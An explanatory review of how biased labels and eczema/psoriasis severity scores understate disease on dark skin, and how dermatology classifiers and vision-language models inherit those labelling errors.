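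The duplicates are the most reliable of these findings. Three experts who checked a sample of image pairs agreed almost perfectly on which were duplicates, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Duplicates matter because one copy can end up in the training set and another in the test set. A model that has memorised a wrong caption is then scored as correct for repeating it. Copies of the same photograph can also carry different labels. One photograph is labelled both as eczema on type III skin and as allergic contact dermatitis on type I skin, so neither its diagnosis nor its skin tone is certain.

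The 32% figure is much less reliable. The three experts' alpha on label errors was only 0.42, and their majority opinion matched the online reviewers' on 67% of the images checked. That sample deliberately included as many doubtful images as clear ones, so agreement across the whole collection could be higher. Still, the gap between 3.4% and 32% is large. The online reviewers were told to accept a label that could be correct in unusual circumstances, but many may have rejected such labels anyway. The true error rate probably lies between the two figures.

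These overall rates also don't show whether errors are more common on dark skin, and checking the images by eye could give the wrong answer. For example, 10% of captions might be wrong in both groups, and reviewers might catch 90% of those errors. If they also rejected 5% of the correct captions on light skin and 20% of those on dark skin, where eczema or psoriasis does not look as they expect, they would report errors in 13.5% of the light-skin images and 27% of the dark-skin images. A developer who deleted every rejected image would remove many correctly labelled examples of disease on dark skin, which the collection already has too few of.

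Experts sometimes reject labels that are based on a biopsy. For *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues used software to rank the images in DDI and other collections by how suspicious their labels seemed, and three experts checked the top of each list. At least two of the experts considered 43 of DDI's 656 labels wrong, and all three agreed on eight. Some of the 43 could be clerical mistakes, and others may be correct labels for cancers that look like something else, such as melanomas without pigment. Gröger and colleagues left all the labels unchanged, and they advise against using a photograph to overrule a diagnosis that came from a biopsy or from following the patient over time.

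## How severity scores understate disease on dark skin

A biopsy can often show whether a growth is cancer, but doctors have no routine laboratory test for how severe a case of eczema or psoriasis is. They look at the skin and score what they see, including how red it is. Doctors use the scores to choose treatments, and researchers use them to decide who can join a drug trial and whether the drug worked. Developers train AI models to predict the scores from photographs. If the scores are too low on dark skin, patients with dark skin may miss out on trials or stronger treatment, and a model trained on those scores will learn to underrate their disease too.

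### How the scores work

The Eczema Area and Severity Index (EASI) combines how much of the skin has eczema with how bad the eczema looks. Oakley (2015), in *What is an EASI score?*, explains the method. The clinician examines four regions (the head and neck, arms, trunk and legs) and grades four signs in each, from 0 for absent to 3 for severe. The signs are redness, thickness or swelling, scratch marks, and lichenification, which is leathery skin with deepened lines. The share of the region with active eczema gives an area score from 0 to 6, where 3 means 30–49%. The total is

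$$\text{EASI} = \sum_r m_r A_r (E_r + T_r + S_r + L_r),$$

where $A_r$ is the area score for region $r$ and the letters in brackets are the grades for the four signs, in the order above. The multiplier $m_r$ allows for the size of the region. It is 0.1 for the head and neck, 0.2 for the arms, 0.3 for the trunk and 0.4 for the legs. For children up to seven, DermNet's *EASI score* gives 0.2 for the head and neck, and the multiplier for the legs falls to 0.3. The multipliers always add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 6 × 12 = 72.

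According to Rehal and Armstrong (2011), in *Health Outcome Measures in Atopic Dermatitis*, the EASI is a modified version of the Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI). The PASI has only three signs, redness, thickness and scaling ($D_r$), each graded from 0 to 4:

$$\text{PASI} = \sum_r m_r A_r (E_r + T_r + D_r).$$

The EASI and the PASI both have a maximum score of 72. Redness can account for a quarter of the points for signs in the EASI and a third in the PASI, so overlooking it usually lowers the score by a larger proportion in psoriasis than in eczema.

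An adult with eczema whose four signs all deserve a 2, with an area score of 3 in every region, should have an EASI of 3 × 8 = 24. If the clinician doesn't see the redness and scores it 0, the total falls to 3 × 6 = 18. Leshem, Hajar and colleagues (2015), in *What the Eczema Area and Severity Index score tells us*, suggest counting scores from 7.1 to 21.0 as moderate and from 21.1 to 50.0 as severe, so the missed redness moves this patient from severe to moderate. Scoring the redness 1 would also do this, since the total would be 21.

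The area score can be wrong as well, because clinicians should count only inflamed skin:

| What the clinician records | Sum of signs | Area score | EASI | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 8 | 3 | 24 | Severe |
| No redness | 6 | 3 | 18 | Moderate |
| No redness, and a smaller rash than there is | 6 | 2 | 12 | Moderate |
| No redness, but healed dark marks as part of the rash | 6 | 4 | 24 | Severe |

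In the third row, the two errors multiply and halve the score. In the last row, they cancel, so the total is right by accident. The first and last rows look the same in a dataset that stores only the total.

Leshem and colleagues chose the bands that agreed best with the Investigator's Global Assessment (IGA), an overall grade that clinicians base partly on redness. The bands are useful for interpreting a score, but they don't provide an independent check on whether a patient with dark skin and a score of 18 really has moderate disease.

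A clinician can follow the instructions exactly and still score the disease too low. Oakley's table defines mild redness as "just perceptible" and moderate redness as "obvious", so the grade depends on how visible the redness is. Sanofi's *Eczema Area and Severity Index Lesion severity atlas* (2025) describes the three grades as pink, dull red and fiery bright red, none of which fits a violet or grey plaque.

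### Consequences for drug trials

Trials of drugs for moderate-to-severe eczema often require an EASI of at least 16. The adult in the example would still qualify with a score of 18. But if the scratch marks had scored 1, the correct total would be 21, and leaving out redness would lower it to 15, too low to enter the trial.

Missing redness can also change the measured effect of a drug. Many trials count the patients whose EASI falls by at least 75%. Suppose treatment clears this adult's redness and scratch marks and reduces the other two signs to 1, with no change in area. The true score falls from 24 to 6, a 75% improvement. If the clinician never saw the redness, the recorded score falls from 18 to 6, or 67%, and the trial counts a successful treatment as a failure. If redness improves less than the other signs, the recorded score overstates the improvement.

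### Black and white children with the same redness score

The best-known evidence that relying on redness may hide severe eczema in Black children comes from a British study, *Reliance on erythema scores may mask severe atopic dermatitis in black children* (Ben-Gashir, Seed and Hay, 2002). The researchers recruited 137 children whose family doctors had recorded eczema, and the analysis included 97 white children and 26 Black children. The same observer examined each child up to four times, six months apart, using an eczema score called SCORAD. It covers redness and other signs, the extent of the rash, itching and lost sleep.

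Before adjustment for the redness score, Black children had slightly lower odds of severe eczema than white children (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.76). After adjustment, their odds were 5.93 times as high (1.94 to 18.12). Among children with the same recorded redness, Black children were much more likely to have severe eczema.

Under-scoring redness on dark skin would produce this result, because the same redness score would then stand for more inflammation. But adjusting for redness is complicated because redness is also part of the severity score. Suppose a white child scores 3 for redness and 5 for other signs, while a Black child scores 1 and 7, so both total 8. Comparing children at equal redness makes the Black child's disease look worse, whether the observer missed two points of redness or the child's eczema really was thicker and less red. The Black child's total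 is too low only in the first case. Since melanin does hide redness, under-scoring probably explains at least part of the result, but measuring how much would require a sign of inflammation that doesn't depend on colour.

Ben-Gashir and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that Black children with eczema are about six times more at risk of severe disease, and Forsyth and colleagues repeat the figure. The figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of risks. If 20% of white children with a given redness score had severe disease, an odds ratio of 5.93 would mean that about 60% of Black children with that score did, which is three times the risk. Across the confidence interval, that 60% could be as low as 33% or as high as 82%. The odds ratio also applies only to children with equal redness scores, so it doesn't show that severe eczema is six times as common among Black children overall.

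### When raters agree and are all wrong

Researchers usually test a severity score by checking whether different raters give the same patient the same result. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison study of clinician-rated atopic dermatitis outcome measures*, had five physicians score the same 25 patients in person in Sydney or Melbourne. The researchers measured each patient's melanin with a handheld device and classed patients with readings above 200 as having skin of colour. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients rather than disagreement among raters.

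| Score | Light skin (11 patients) | Skin of colour (14 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| EASI | 0.83 (0.66–0.94) | 0.77 (0.60–0.91) |
| SCORAD without itching and sleep | 0.68 (0.44–0.88) | 0.74 (0.54–0.89) |
| IGA | 0.80 (0.62–0.93) | 0.70 (0.49–0.87) |

The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the study found no clear difference between the groups. Redness did not add to the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues recommend the EASI for patients of all skin colours.

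Their results support the claim that the EASI is reliable, but a reliable score can still be too low. Let $\theta_i$ be patient $i$'s true severity, $b$ the amount by which every rater underestimates disease on dark skin, and $e_{ij}$ rater $j$'s own random error. The recorded score is

$$Y_{ij} = \theta_i - b + e_{ij},$$

and the intraclass correlation among patients with dark skin is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

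An error $b$ shared by all raters does not affect the correlation between their scores. If every rater gave 14, 24 and 34 to three patients with true scores of 20, 30 and 40, the correlation would be 1. Redness would add little to the disagreement whether the physicians all judged it correctly or all missed it to the same extent.

Agreement may be much worse when raters work from photographs, as they often do when labelling images for AI. In an earlier study, *The reliability and validity of outcome measures for atopic dermatitis* (2015), Zhao, Wijayanti and colleagues showed full-body photographs of 18 patients to five trained assessors. The correlation between assessors' EASI scores was 0.64 for patients with the lightest skin, 0.46 for the middle group and −0.05 for those with the darkest. A value near zero means that scores for the same patient differed as much as scores for different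 patients. One table in the paper gives 0.509 instead of −0.05, but this is probably a copying error, because the same number and confidence interval appear elsewhere in the table for all 18 patients.

Only four patients were in the darkest group, and the interval for their correlation runs from −0.20 to 0.66. Any four patients might also happen to be similar to one another, which lowers the correlation even if raters disagree no more than usual. Removing redness from the score left the correlation near zero (−0.07), so redness can't have been the only problem. The assessors couldn't feel the skin for thickness or heat, which would make scoring harder at any skin tone.

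The 2015 study also had a South African dermatologist score the photographs. More than 95% of her patients had skin of type V or VI, yet her results on different eczema scores did not correlate significantly with each other in the darkest group. Lunjani and colleagues cite this study as evidence that experience with dark skin does not solve the problem. The evidence is weak because the darkest group had only four patients, and two rankings of four patients would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

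### Adding a point for redness

The simplest proposal is to raise the redness score by one on dark skin. Oakley advises doing so when in doubt, and *Diagnosis, assessment and management of atopic dermatitis*, which gives guidance to Australian family doctors, mentions the same adjustment. In the worked example, where the true redness grade is 2 and the true EASI is 24, the added point has these effects:

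| Redness grade the clinician sees | EASI as scored | EASI with the added point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 21 |
| 1 | 21 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 27 |

Adding one point to the redness score is correct only if the clinician underestimated redness by exactly one grade. A patient whose redness the clinician could not see stays in the moderate band even with the extra point, while one whose redness was easy to see gets a score that is too high. If a trial adds the point at every visit, the redness score can never return to 0 in a region where any eczema remains, so the drug looks less effective than it is.

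Bissonnette, Jankicevic and colleagues (2023), in *Ethnicity, Race and Skin Color*, report that some trial investigators add the point for missed redness, but not systematically, and that its effect on the EASI has been little studied. Unless an AI training dataset records which scores include the point, two identical photographs can have different labels, and a developer who tries to correct for missed redness may correct some scores twice.

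### Replacing redness with other signs

In their 2017 study, Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the EASI's redness scale with shades of grey for patients with skin of colour. The correlation between raters was 0.78 with the grey scale, almost the same as the 0.77 with the ordinary EASI. The grey scale could still give more accurate scores.

Another option is to drop redness and multiply the rest of the score by 4/3, so that the maximum remains 72. This works for the adult in the example, because 18 × 4/3 = 24. It works less well when redness differs from the other signs. For a recent flare with redness at 3 and the other signs at 1, rescaling lowers the sign total from 6 to 4. For an old plaque with redness at 1 and the other signs at 3, it raises the total from 10 to 12. The new score would therefore underrate recent flares and overrate long-standing disease.

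The other signs also vary in visibility with skin tone. Bissonnette and colleagues note that scratch marks are often harder to see on dark skin, while lichenification is usually more obvious. Pigment changes are a poor substitute for redness because some people who apply for eczema trials have them without active disease. A separate score for dark skin would need careful calibration before anyone could compare its results with those for light skin.

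### Asking patients

The Patient-Oriented SCORAD (PO-SCORAD) lets patients, who know how much they itch and what colour their skin usually is, score their own eczema. Researchers adapted it for darker skin after the original gave less consistent results on repeat testing in some groups than in others. Lunjani and colleagues report that a study in seven African countries validated the adapted version, and they consider it useful for following the disease between appointments.

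Hartford, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a novel patient-reported outcome instrument assessing atopic dermatitis-associated xerosis*, examined a narrower measure in patients with skin of type IV or darker, who rated their worst skin dryness over the past week from 0 to 10. The EASI does not count dryness, so this rating adds information, but it cannot replace a measure of inflammation.

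Self-reports have biases of their own. Bissonnette and colleagues cite evidence that patients of different races and ethnicities answer some questions differently, including one about embarrassment and one about how much trouble the treatment causes. Two people with equally severe eczema could therefore get different scores. A photograph doesn't show how badly someone slept, so a model would also struggle to predict a self-reported score from an image alone. Self-reports may be more useful as a check on EASI scores. If patients with dark skin report much more itching than patients with light skin at the same EASI, their EASI scores may be too low, although the itching itself could differ between groups.

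### Measuring inflammation with instruments

Forsyth and colleagues recommend measurements that don't rely on a clinician's eye. High-frequency ultrasound can detect thickening of the epidermis, which one study found increases with eczema activity, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from increased blood flow. They also recommend colour-measuring devices, citing work suggesting that these detect redness whatever the skin's pigment. But several commercial devices give higher redness readings on darker skin even without inflammation.

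Ultrasound avoids this problem, but years of scratching can leave skin thick even when it is not currently inflamed. Skin temperature also varies with the room and the part of the body. None of these instruments can be used on a photograph that is already in a dataset. They may be most practical for a smaller group of new patients, whom clinicians would score at the same visit, to estimate how far the clinicians' scores fall short at each skin tone.

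### What AI severity models learn to predict

Most AI severity models learn from the same visual scores. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence models in evaluating inflammatory skin disease*, reviewed 45 studies published between 2017 and November 2023. Forty-four used experts' grading as the reference, and one used a diagnosis from tissue examined under a microscope. The PASI was the most common score. Only ten studies gave any data on skin tone.

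In the studies that Cai and colleagues could combine, the models had a sensitivity of 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of cases with a given expert grade that the model graded the same way. For eczema models that used the EASI, it was 97.3%. A model that matched its experts 97% of the time would also repeat most of their errors. Cai and colleagues call for studies with objective reference standards.

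A newer model has the same kind of reference standard. *Educational Artificial Intelligence Software to Support Assessment of Atopic Dermatitis Severity* (Yamanaka, Pak and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,676 smartphone photographs from 1,016 adults at 16 Japanese institutions. A committee of dermatologists agreed on a grade from 0 to 3 for each of the four EASI signs, and the model learned to predict those grades. Its area under the curve for separating grades of 2 or more from lower grades ranged from 0.825 to 0.860 across the four signs and was highest for redness.

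Redness could well be the sign that transfers worst to other populations. The model learned to grade it from patients in Japan, where very dark skin is uncommon, so its accuracy there is weak evidence of how well it would grade a violet plaque on type VI skin. Yamanaka and colleagues intend the software to teach doctors to score more consistently. Doctors who learned from it in a country with more varied skin tones might agree with each other more often and still miss the same redness.

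## How a model learns the labelling errors

Training rewards a model for predicting the recorded label, so a model that learns well from biased labels will repeat the bias. However, it can miss a smaller or much larger share of cases than the people who labelled the images, depending on how clear the cases are.

### From biased labels to a shifted cut-off

Take all the training photographs that look much like one particular rash, and suppose that a share $q$ of them carry the label "eczema". If the model gives each of them a probability $f$ of being eczema, its average loss on them, under the loss function that most classifiers use, is

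$$-q\log f-(1-q)\log(1-f).$$

This is lowest when $f=q$. A well-trained model therefore estimates how often people label such photographs "eczema", which may differ from how often the photographs show eczema.

Now let $p$ be the true probability that such a photograph shows eczema. Suppose that the labels for one skin-tone group miss a share $m$ of true cases and wrongly add a share $w$ of people without the disease. The model then learns

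$$q=(1-m)p+w(1-p).$$

If it answers "eczema" whenever its output is above one half, it does so only when

$$p>\frac{\tfrac12-w}{1-m-w}.$$

If the labels include no wrongly added cases ($w=0$), the condition becomes $p>1/(2(1-m))$. The threshold for $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.69 when the labels miss 28% of cases, and to 0.83 when they miss 40%.

| True probability of eczema | Model's output if labels miss 28% | Model's output if labels miss 40% |
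|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

In the middle row, two patients are equally likely to have eczema, but the model diagnoses it only in the patient from the group with better labels.

The effect on patients depends on how many cases fall in the doubtful range. If every case of eczema were unmistakable ($p=1$), a model trained on labels that miss 40% of them would output 0.6 for each case and find them all, including those the labels missed. If the labels missed 60%, the output could never rise above 0.4, and the model would find none. The photo panel for the DDI images missed about 60% of cancers on dark skin, so under these assumptions a model trained on such labels would never classify a lesion on dark skin as malignant.

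### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the model has enough images and flexibility to match $q$ closely, that there are only two possible labels, and that the cut-off is one half. With several possible diseases, a model usually answers with the most probable one. A model that gives eczema a probability of 0.45 would still answer eczema if the other labels were spread over five diseases, but not if annotators had called all the remaining rashes lichen planus.

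It also assumes that errors depend only on the disease and the group, the kind of noise that Wang and colleagues analyse. In that case, the model still ranks patients within a group in the same order, and a developer who knew $m$ and $w$ could correct for the errors with a lower cut-off for that group. Errors that depend on the image are harder to correct. Suppose that redness is clear in five eighths of eczema cases on dark skin, where annotators miss 10%, and faint in the other three eighths, where they miss 90%. They miss 40% overall, as before. But the model now needs a true probability of only 0.56 to diagnose eczema when the redness is clear, and it never diagnoses eczema when the redness is faint, so a single lower cut-off for dark skin could not correct both.

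The last assumption is that the model can tell the groups apart. Developers do not have to give it the patient's skin type for this. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict the group from the image alone. On Fitzpatrick17k, the collection of atlas photographs, the classifiers separated skin types I–III from IV–VI with an area under the curve of 0.891. A disease model can use the same information, because its ideal output is a weighted average over groups:

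$$P(Y\mid x)=\sum_a P(Y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x).$$

The model learns a separate rule for each group if the image makes the group obvious, and one average rule for everyone if the image gives no hint of it. For example, labels might miss a quarter of cases in a group that makes up a fifth of the images, and none in the other group. If a model diagnoses disease when the predicted chance of a positive label reaches 0.5, the true probability of disease would have to reach 0.67 in the under-labelled group if the model recognised that group, or 0.53 for everyone if it could not.

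Jones and Glocker tested the effect of labelling errors by changing a quarter of the positive labels in one group to negative, across 11 combinations of medical dataset and patient group. They found no significant loss of accuracy where the group was harder to recognise from the images (an area under the curve below 0.9), including for skin tone in Fitzpatrick17k. Where the group was easier to recognise, as in chest X-rays, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy.

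Their result for skin tone is mildly reassuring, but they chose at random which labels to change. Where annotators overlook faint redness, the faintness itself predicts the missing label, so a model can learn the error without recognising dark skin. A quarter is also well below the half at which a model stops finding even obvious cases.

Leaving skin type out of the training data does not protect the model either. Jones and colleagues proved that an ideally trained model ignores group features only if they do not help predict the label once the lesion is known. If annotators label equally ill patients differently by skin tone, skin tone helps predict the label, and training will favour a model that uses it.

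### Random slips and repeated mistakes

If labels miss real cases and add false ones at the same rate ($m=w$), the formula gives a bar of exactly one half whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong. Such errors weaken the signal the model has to find, but more images can make up for that.

*Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels* tested models that classify microscope images of tissue by adding wrong labels to their training data. The models could compensate until about 10% of samples were mislabelled in a task with two possible labels, and about 20% in tasks with more. These limits may not hold for errors that correlate with something visible in the image.

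A neural network can also memorise a wrong label. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, reports that networks first learn meaningful patterns and later fit the noise in their training labels. Memorising an isolated error mostly affects the one photograph it came from. But when annotators repeatedly leave out faint redness, the model learns the omission as a pattern and will apply it to new patients.

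More data makes a model more likely to learn the labelling errors. Suppose a rash on dark skin is eczema 75% of the time, and annotators miss 40% of those cases, so they label the rash "eczema" only 45% of the time. In a dataset of 100 such photographs, there is about a 13% chance that more than half are labelled "eczema" and the model learns the right answer by luck. With 10,000 photographs, the chance is practically zero.

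### Melanoma classifiers trained on two sets of labels

The clearest early demonstration with real labels is *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020), which used magnified images of 402 melanomas and 402 harmless moles, all biopsied. About 21 dermatologists from nine German university hospitals had judged each image, and their majority vote supplied a second set of labels. The vote mislabelled 141 of the melanomas as moles and 136 of the moles as melanomas.

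Hekler and colleagues trained the same type of network on each set of labels and tested it against both, on 384 of the images:

| | Accuracy against dermatologists' labels | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on dermatologists' labels | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Trained on biopsy labels | 64.5% | 73.8% |

A developer with only the dermatologists' labels would have chosen the first network, which scored more than ten points higher against those labels but was almost ten points worse at recognising melanoma.

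The network's 75% agreement with the dermatologists is also evidence that it learned their mistakes. Their vote matched the biopsy for 250 of the 384 test images, or 65%. If their errors had been random, even a network that matched every biopsy result would have agreed with them only about 65% of the time. To reach 75%, it had to predict some of their errors from the image. Hekler and colleagues draw the same conclusion by comparing sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless moles correctly identified).

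The experiment is small, used a single network design and dates from 2020, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Its lesions, like those in DDI, had all looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so they were harder to diagnose than average. The study shows that a network can learn experts' shared errors from as few as 804 images, but it did not compare skin tones, so other evidence is needed to establish whether those errors differ between light and dark skin.

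### SkinCon and concept bottleneck models

That evidence comes from labels for visible signs. In *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists listed 48 signs, such as plaque, scale, ulcer and erythema. One dermatologist then marked which signs were present in each of 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick17k and all 656 from DDI.

Developers use these annotations to build concept bottleneck models. Such a model first estimates from the image how likely each sign is, then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone:

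$$\text{score}=b+\sum_k v_k c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the estimate for sign $k$, $v_k$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. In the SkinCon paper's own example, an ulcer counted strongly towards cancer (weight 1.19) and a flat patch against it (−0.96). A doctor can see which signs led to an answer and correct one that looks wrong. On the DDI photographs of dark skin, however, this model had an area under the curve of only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

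The SkinCon annotations appeared very reliable in two quality checks, but the first could not detect signs that the annotator had left out. In that check, a dermatologist reviewed 323 images and agreed with 97.6% of the signs the annotator had ticked, but was shown only those signs.

In the second check, two other dermatologists annotated 956 images from scratch and agreed with SkinCon 94% of the time. The average image has only about three of its 48 boxes ticked, so if the 94% counts every box, someone who ticked nothing would have scored about 93%. Neither result is broken down by skin tone, and dermatologists who overlook the same faint redness would still agree with one another.

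### Comparing skin tones within a disease

Li and colleagues looked for differences between skin tones in the Fitzpatrick17k part of SkinCon. A simple count of ticks would have been misleading. If the photographs of light skin included more psoriasis and those of dark skin more vitiligo, which turns patches of skin white, annotators would mark less redness on dark skin without missing any. The study therefore fitted a model in which every disease has its own starting level:

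$$\log\frac{P(C=1)}{1-P(C=1)}=\alpha_d+\beta D.$$

$C$ is 1 if the annotator ticked the sign, $\alpha_d$ is the starting level for disease $d$, and $D$ is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light. The disease-adjusted odds ratio, $e^{\beta}$, is the factor by which the odds of a tick change from light to dark skin within the same disease. Diseases in which annotators ticked the sign on every image, or on none, provide no information about this factor, so they were left out of the analysis.

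The odds ratio for erythema was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.23). The same ratio can mean a larger or smaller change in percentage, depending on how often annotators marked redness on light skin. In a disease where they marked it on 90% of the light-skin images, the ratio corresponds to about 60% of the dark-skin images.

| Sign | Annotations | Annotations, with a second set of skin-type labels | Model's predictions, as yes or no |
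|---|---|---|---|
| Erythema | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Hyperpigmentation (darker patches) | 6.2 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Hypopigmentation (paler patches) | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

A general difference in how carefully the annotator labelled light and dark skin is an unlikely explanation, because there was no clear difference between skin tones for papules (small bumps) and scale, which do not depend on colour. The results also held when Li and colleagues included the near-duplicate photographs that they had removed from the main analysis, which left 1,176 images of light skin and 242 of dark skin.

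The last column comes from a concept bottleneck model that Li and colleagues trained on the annotations without giving it anyone's skin type. They trained it five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the images and testing it only on those. Its estimated probabilities gave an odds ratio for erythema of 0.25 (0.17 to 0.32), somewhat weaker than the 0.17 in the annotations. When the researchers converted the probabilities into yes-or-no answers, with each sign present as often as in the annotations, the ratio was also 0.17.

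A model reproduces both real differences between skin tones and labelling errors, and the differences in pigment marks may be partly real. But annotators probably missed redness on dark skin. If so, the model's explanations will mention redness less often on dark skin, even when it is present, and a doctor trying to correct those explanations from the same photograph may miss it too.

### Why error detectors agree with the error

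Developers often look for wrong labels with software that compares each label with a model's predictions. Li and colleagues tested three such methods:

- *Confident learning* flags a label when a model trained without that image gives it a low probability.
- *Training dynamics* tracks how strongly the model favours the recorded label over the opposite one during training, and flags labels that it keeps resisting.
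- *Evidential uncertainty* flags images for which the model estimates that it has little evidence.

To find likely omissions, Li and colleagues used SkinCAP, a set of dermatologist-checked captions for the same photographs. They took 643 images on which SkinCon recorded no erythema. The captions for 188 of these mentioned redness or a violet colour, so a good detector should rank those images as more suspicious than the rest. As a baseline, they ranked the images by disease alone. An image counted as suspicious if annotators had marked redness on most images of the same disease.

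| Area under the curve | All images | Dark skin | Light skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-only baseline | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Training dynamics | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Confident learning | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Evidential uncertainty | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

All three detectors did worse than the baseline, and on dark skin their performance was close to chance, although the dark-skin results are based on only 37 likely omissions.

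The derivation suggests why confident learning catches occasional labelling errors but misses habitual ones. Suppose that annotators overlook 10% of clear redness and 80% of faint redness. For an image with clear redness, the model learns a 90% probability that the sign is present, so confident learning flags a label of "absent" as a likely error. For an image with faint redness, the model learns a probability of only 20%, so confident learning accepts the same label even though it is wrong.

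Training dynamics also fail to reveal these errors, because the model learns a wrong label as easily as a correct one when it fits the pattern in the data. Evidential uncertainty does not measure whether the model's prediction differs from the label, and training on hundreds of similar images with the same omission can leave the model confident in the wrong answer.

Accepting the flags from confident learning could make the labels worse. The method flagged existing erythema marks about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged missing ones only about half as often. A developer who accepted the flags would delete erythema marks on dark skin more readily than add them. For hyperpigmentation, the method flagged missing marks about 2.5 to 3.8 times as often on dark skin, so accepting those flags would add still more of them there.

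The detector test may favour the baseline. The dermatologists who wrote the captions also proposed diagnoses, so they may have mentioned redness because they expected it in that disease, and the baseline relies on the same association between disease and redness. The captions also did not confirm that annotators missed more redness on dark skin. If annotators had, captions for images without an erythema mark should mention redness more often on dark skin than on light skin. The disease-adjusted odds ratio was 0.93, but the interval ran from 0.16 to 1.81 and the check used only 109 images, so it was unlikely to settle the question.

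The study also used only one dataset and one model. Its adjustment does not remove any differences in stage, treatment or body site between photographs of the same disease. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on DDI, which has the same 48 annotations.

### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. They learn from pictures paired with captions, articles and other writing, using the same kind of loss function to predict each next word. If captions seldom mention redness on dark skin, such a model will tend to give words for redness a low probability when describing dark skin. Unlike a classifier trained only on images and labels, however, it may also learn from text explaining that inflammation can look violet or grey on dark skin, which could counteract the effect of the captions.

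Some specialised models reuse existing labels. SkinGPT-4 was trained partly on SkinCon's annotations, and *DermETAS-SNA LLM* (2025) describes an assistant whose image classifier also builds on those annotations. For *SkinGPT-R1* (2025), developers made written chains of reasoning from images, captions and existing labels. If a label is wrong, the resulting text may be a fluent argument for the wrong disease.

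SkinGPT-4 performs worse on dark skin. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), dermatologists judged its answers for 300 cases of six common diseases, and the scores for the lightest and darkest skin differed by 0.10 to 0.15. The study attributes the gap to a shortage of dark skin in the training data. Biased labels would produce a similar gap, and the test cannot show which cause is responsible.

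The 2026 results for cancer conflict. Bhagwat and colleagues found that two general-purpose models named the correct cancer less often on dark skin in DDI, where the mix of cancers also differs by skin tone. But *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) found no consistent decline on darker skin among 460 lesions with confirmed diagnoses. Given only magnified images, GPT-5.2 called 79% of the malignant lesions malignant in the darkest of five skin-tone groups and 48% in the lightest. A model that had learned to underdiagnose cancer on dark skin would show the opposite pattern.

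The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Frederickson and colleagues did not match the groups by disease, and they merged the two darkest of the six skin shades in their source collection because very few of its lesions were on the darkest skin. Magnified images also show pigment details that ordinary photographs do not.

Bhagwat and colleagues also gave the models false skin types, for example by describing a patient with light skin as type V–VI. Among 97 cancers, ChatGPT dropped the correct diagnosis from its three suggestions in ten cases and gained it in two. Gemini dropped it in six and gained it in five. ChatGPT may have learned to connect certain diagnoses with the words for skin type, but its result was only just significant (P = 0.043) and came from an exploratory analysis.

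The evidence is thinner for rashes. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant* (2026) tested a commercial product and Claude Sonnet 4 on 87 images, 60 of which showed inflammatory disease. The product's accuracy was 86% on light skin and 83% on dark skin. However, it could also ask for the patient's history, and the researchers wrote one typical history for each disease and used it for every skin tone, so a system can score well on this test even if it interprets the image poorly. Claude had only the images and was right on seven of 29 for light skin and eight of 29 for dark skin, too few to compare.

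The same study found a clearer difference in treatment advice. Dermatologists rated the two systems' management plans 4.20 and 4.35 out of 5 for light skin, but 3.47 and 3.44 for dark skin. The difference came mainly from the inflammatory diseases. Both systems received the correct diagnosis before they wrote the plans, so a wrong diagnosis cannot explain the lower ratings. Vision-language models may have learned something else about dark skin that makes their advice worse.

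If these models inherit labelling errors, the errors are most likely to appear in how they describe the skin. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), dermatologists rated a small sample of answers from four openly available models. When the diagnosis was wrong, the models' medical statements were often still accurate, but their descriptions of the skin were much vaguer. On hospital photographs, the best model scored 4.3 out of 5 for specific description when its diagnosis was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. The study did not compare skin tones, and the models are small and no longer recent.

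Jiang and colleagues also identified a way for clinicians' errors to affect a model's answers after training. GPT-4.1 included the correct diagnosis among its three suggestions in 47% of cases when the referring doctor's notes proposed a diagnosis, and in 32% when they did not. Part of the difference may be because doctors proposed diagnoses in easier cases, but a model that relies on the doctor's suggestion will also repeat a wrong one.

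Examples in a prompt can influence a model in a similar way to training data. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that adding labelled examples made a small model better at recognising malignant lesions on dark skin and worse on light skin. Faulty labels in such examples could therefore affect a model's diagnoses even if its training data had no labelling errors.

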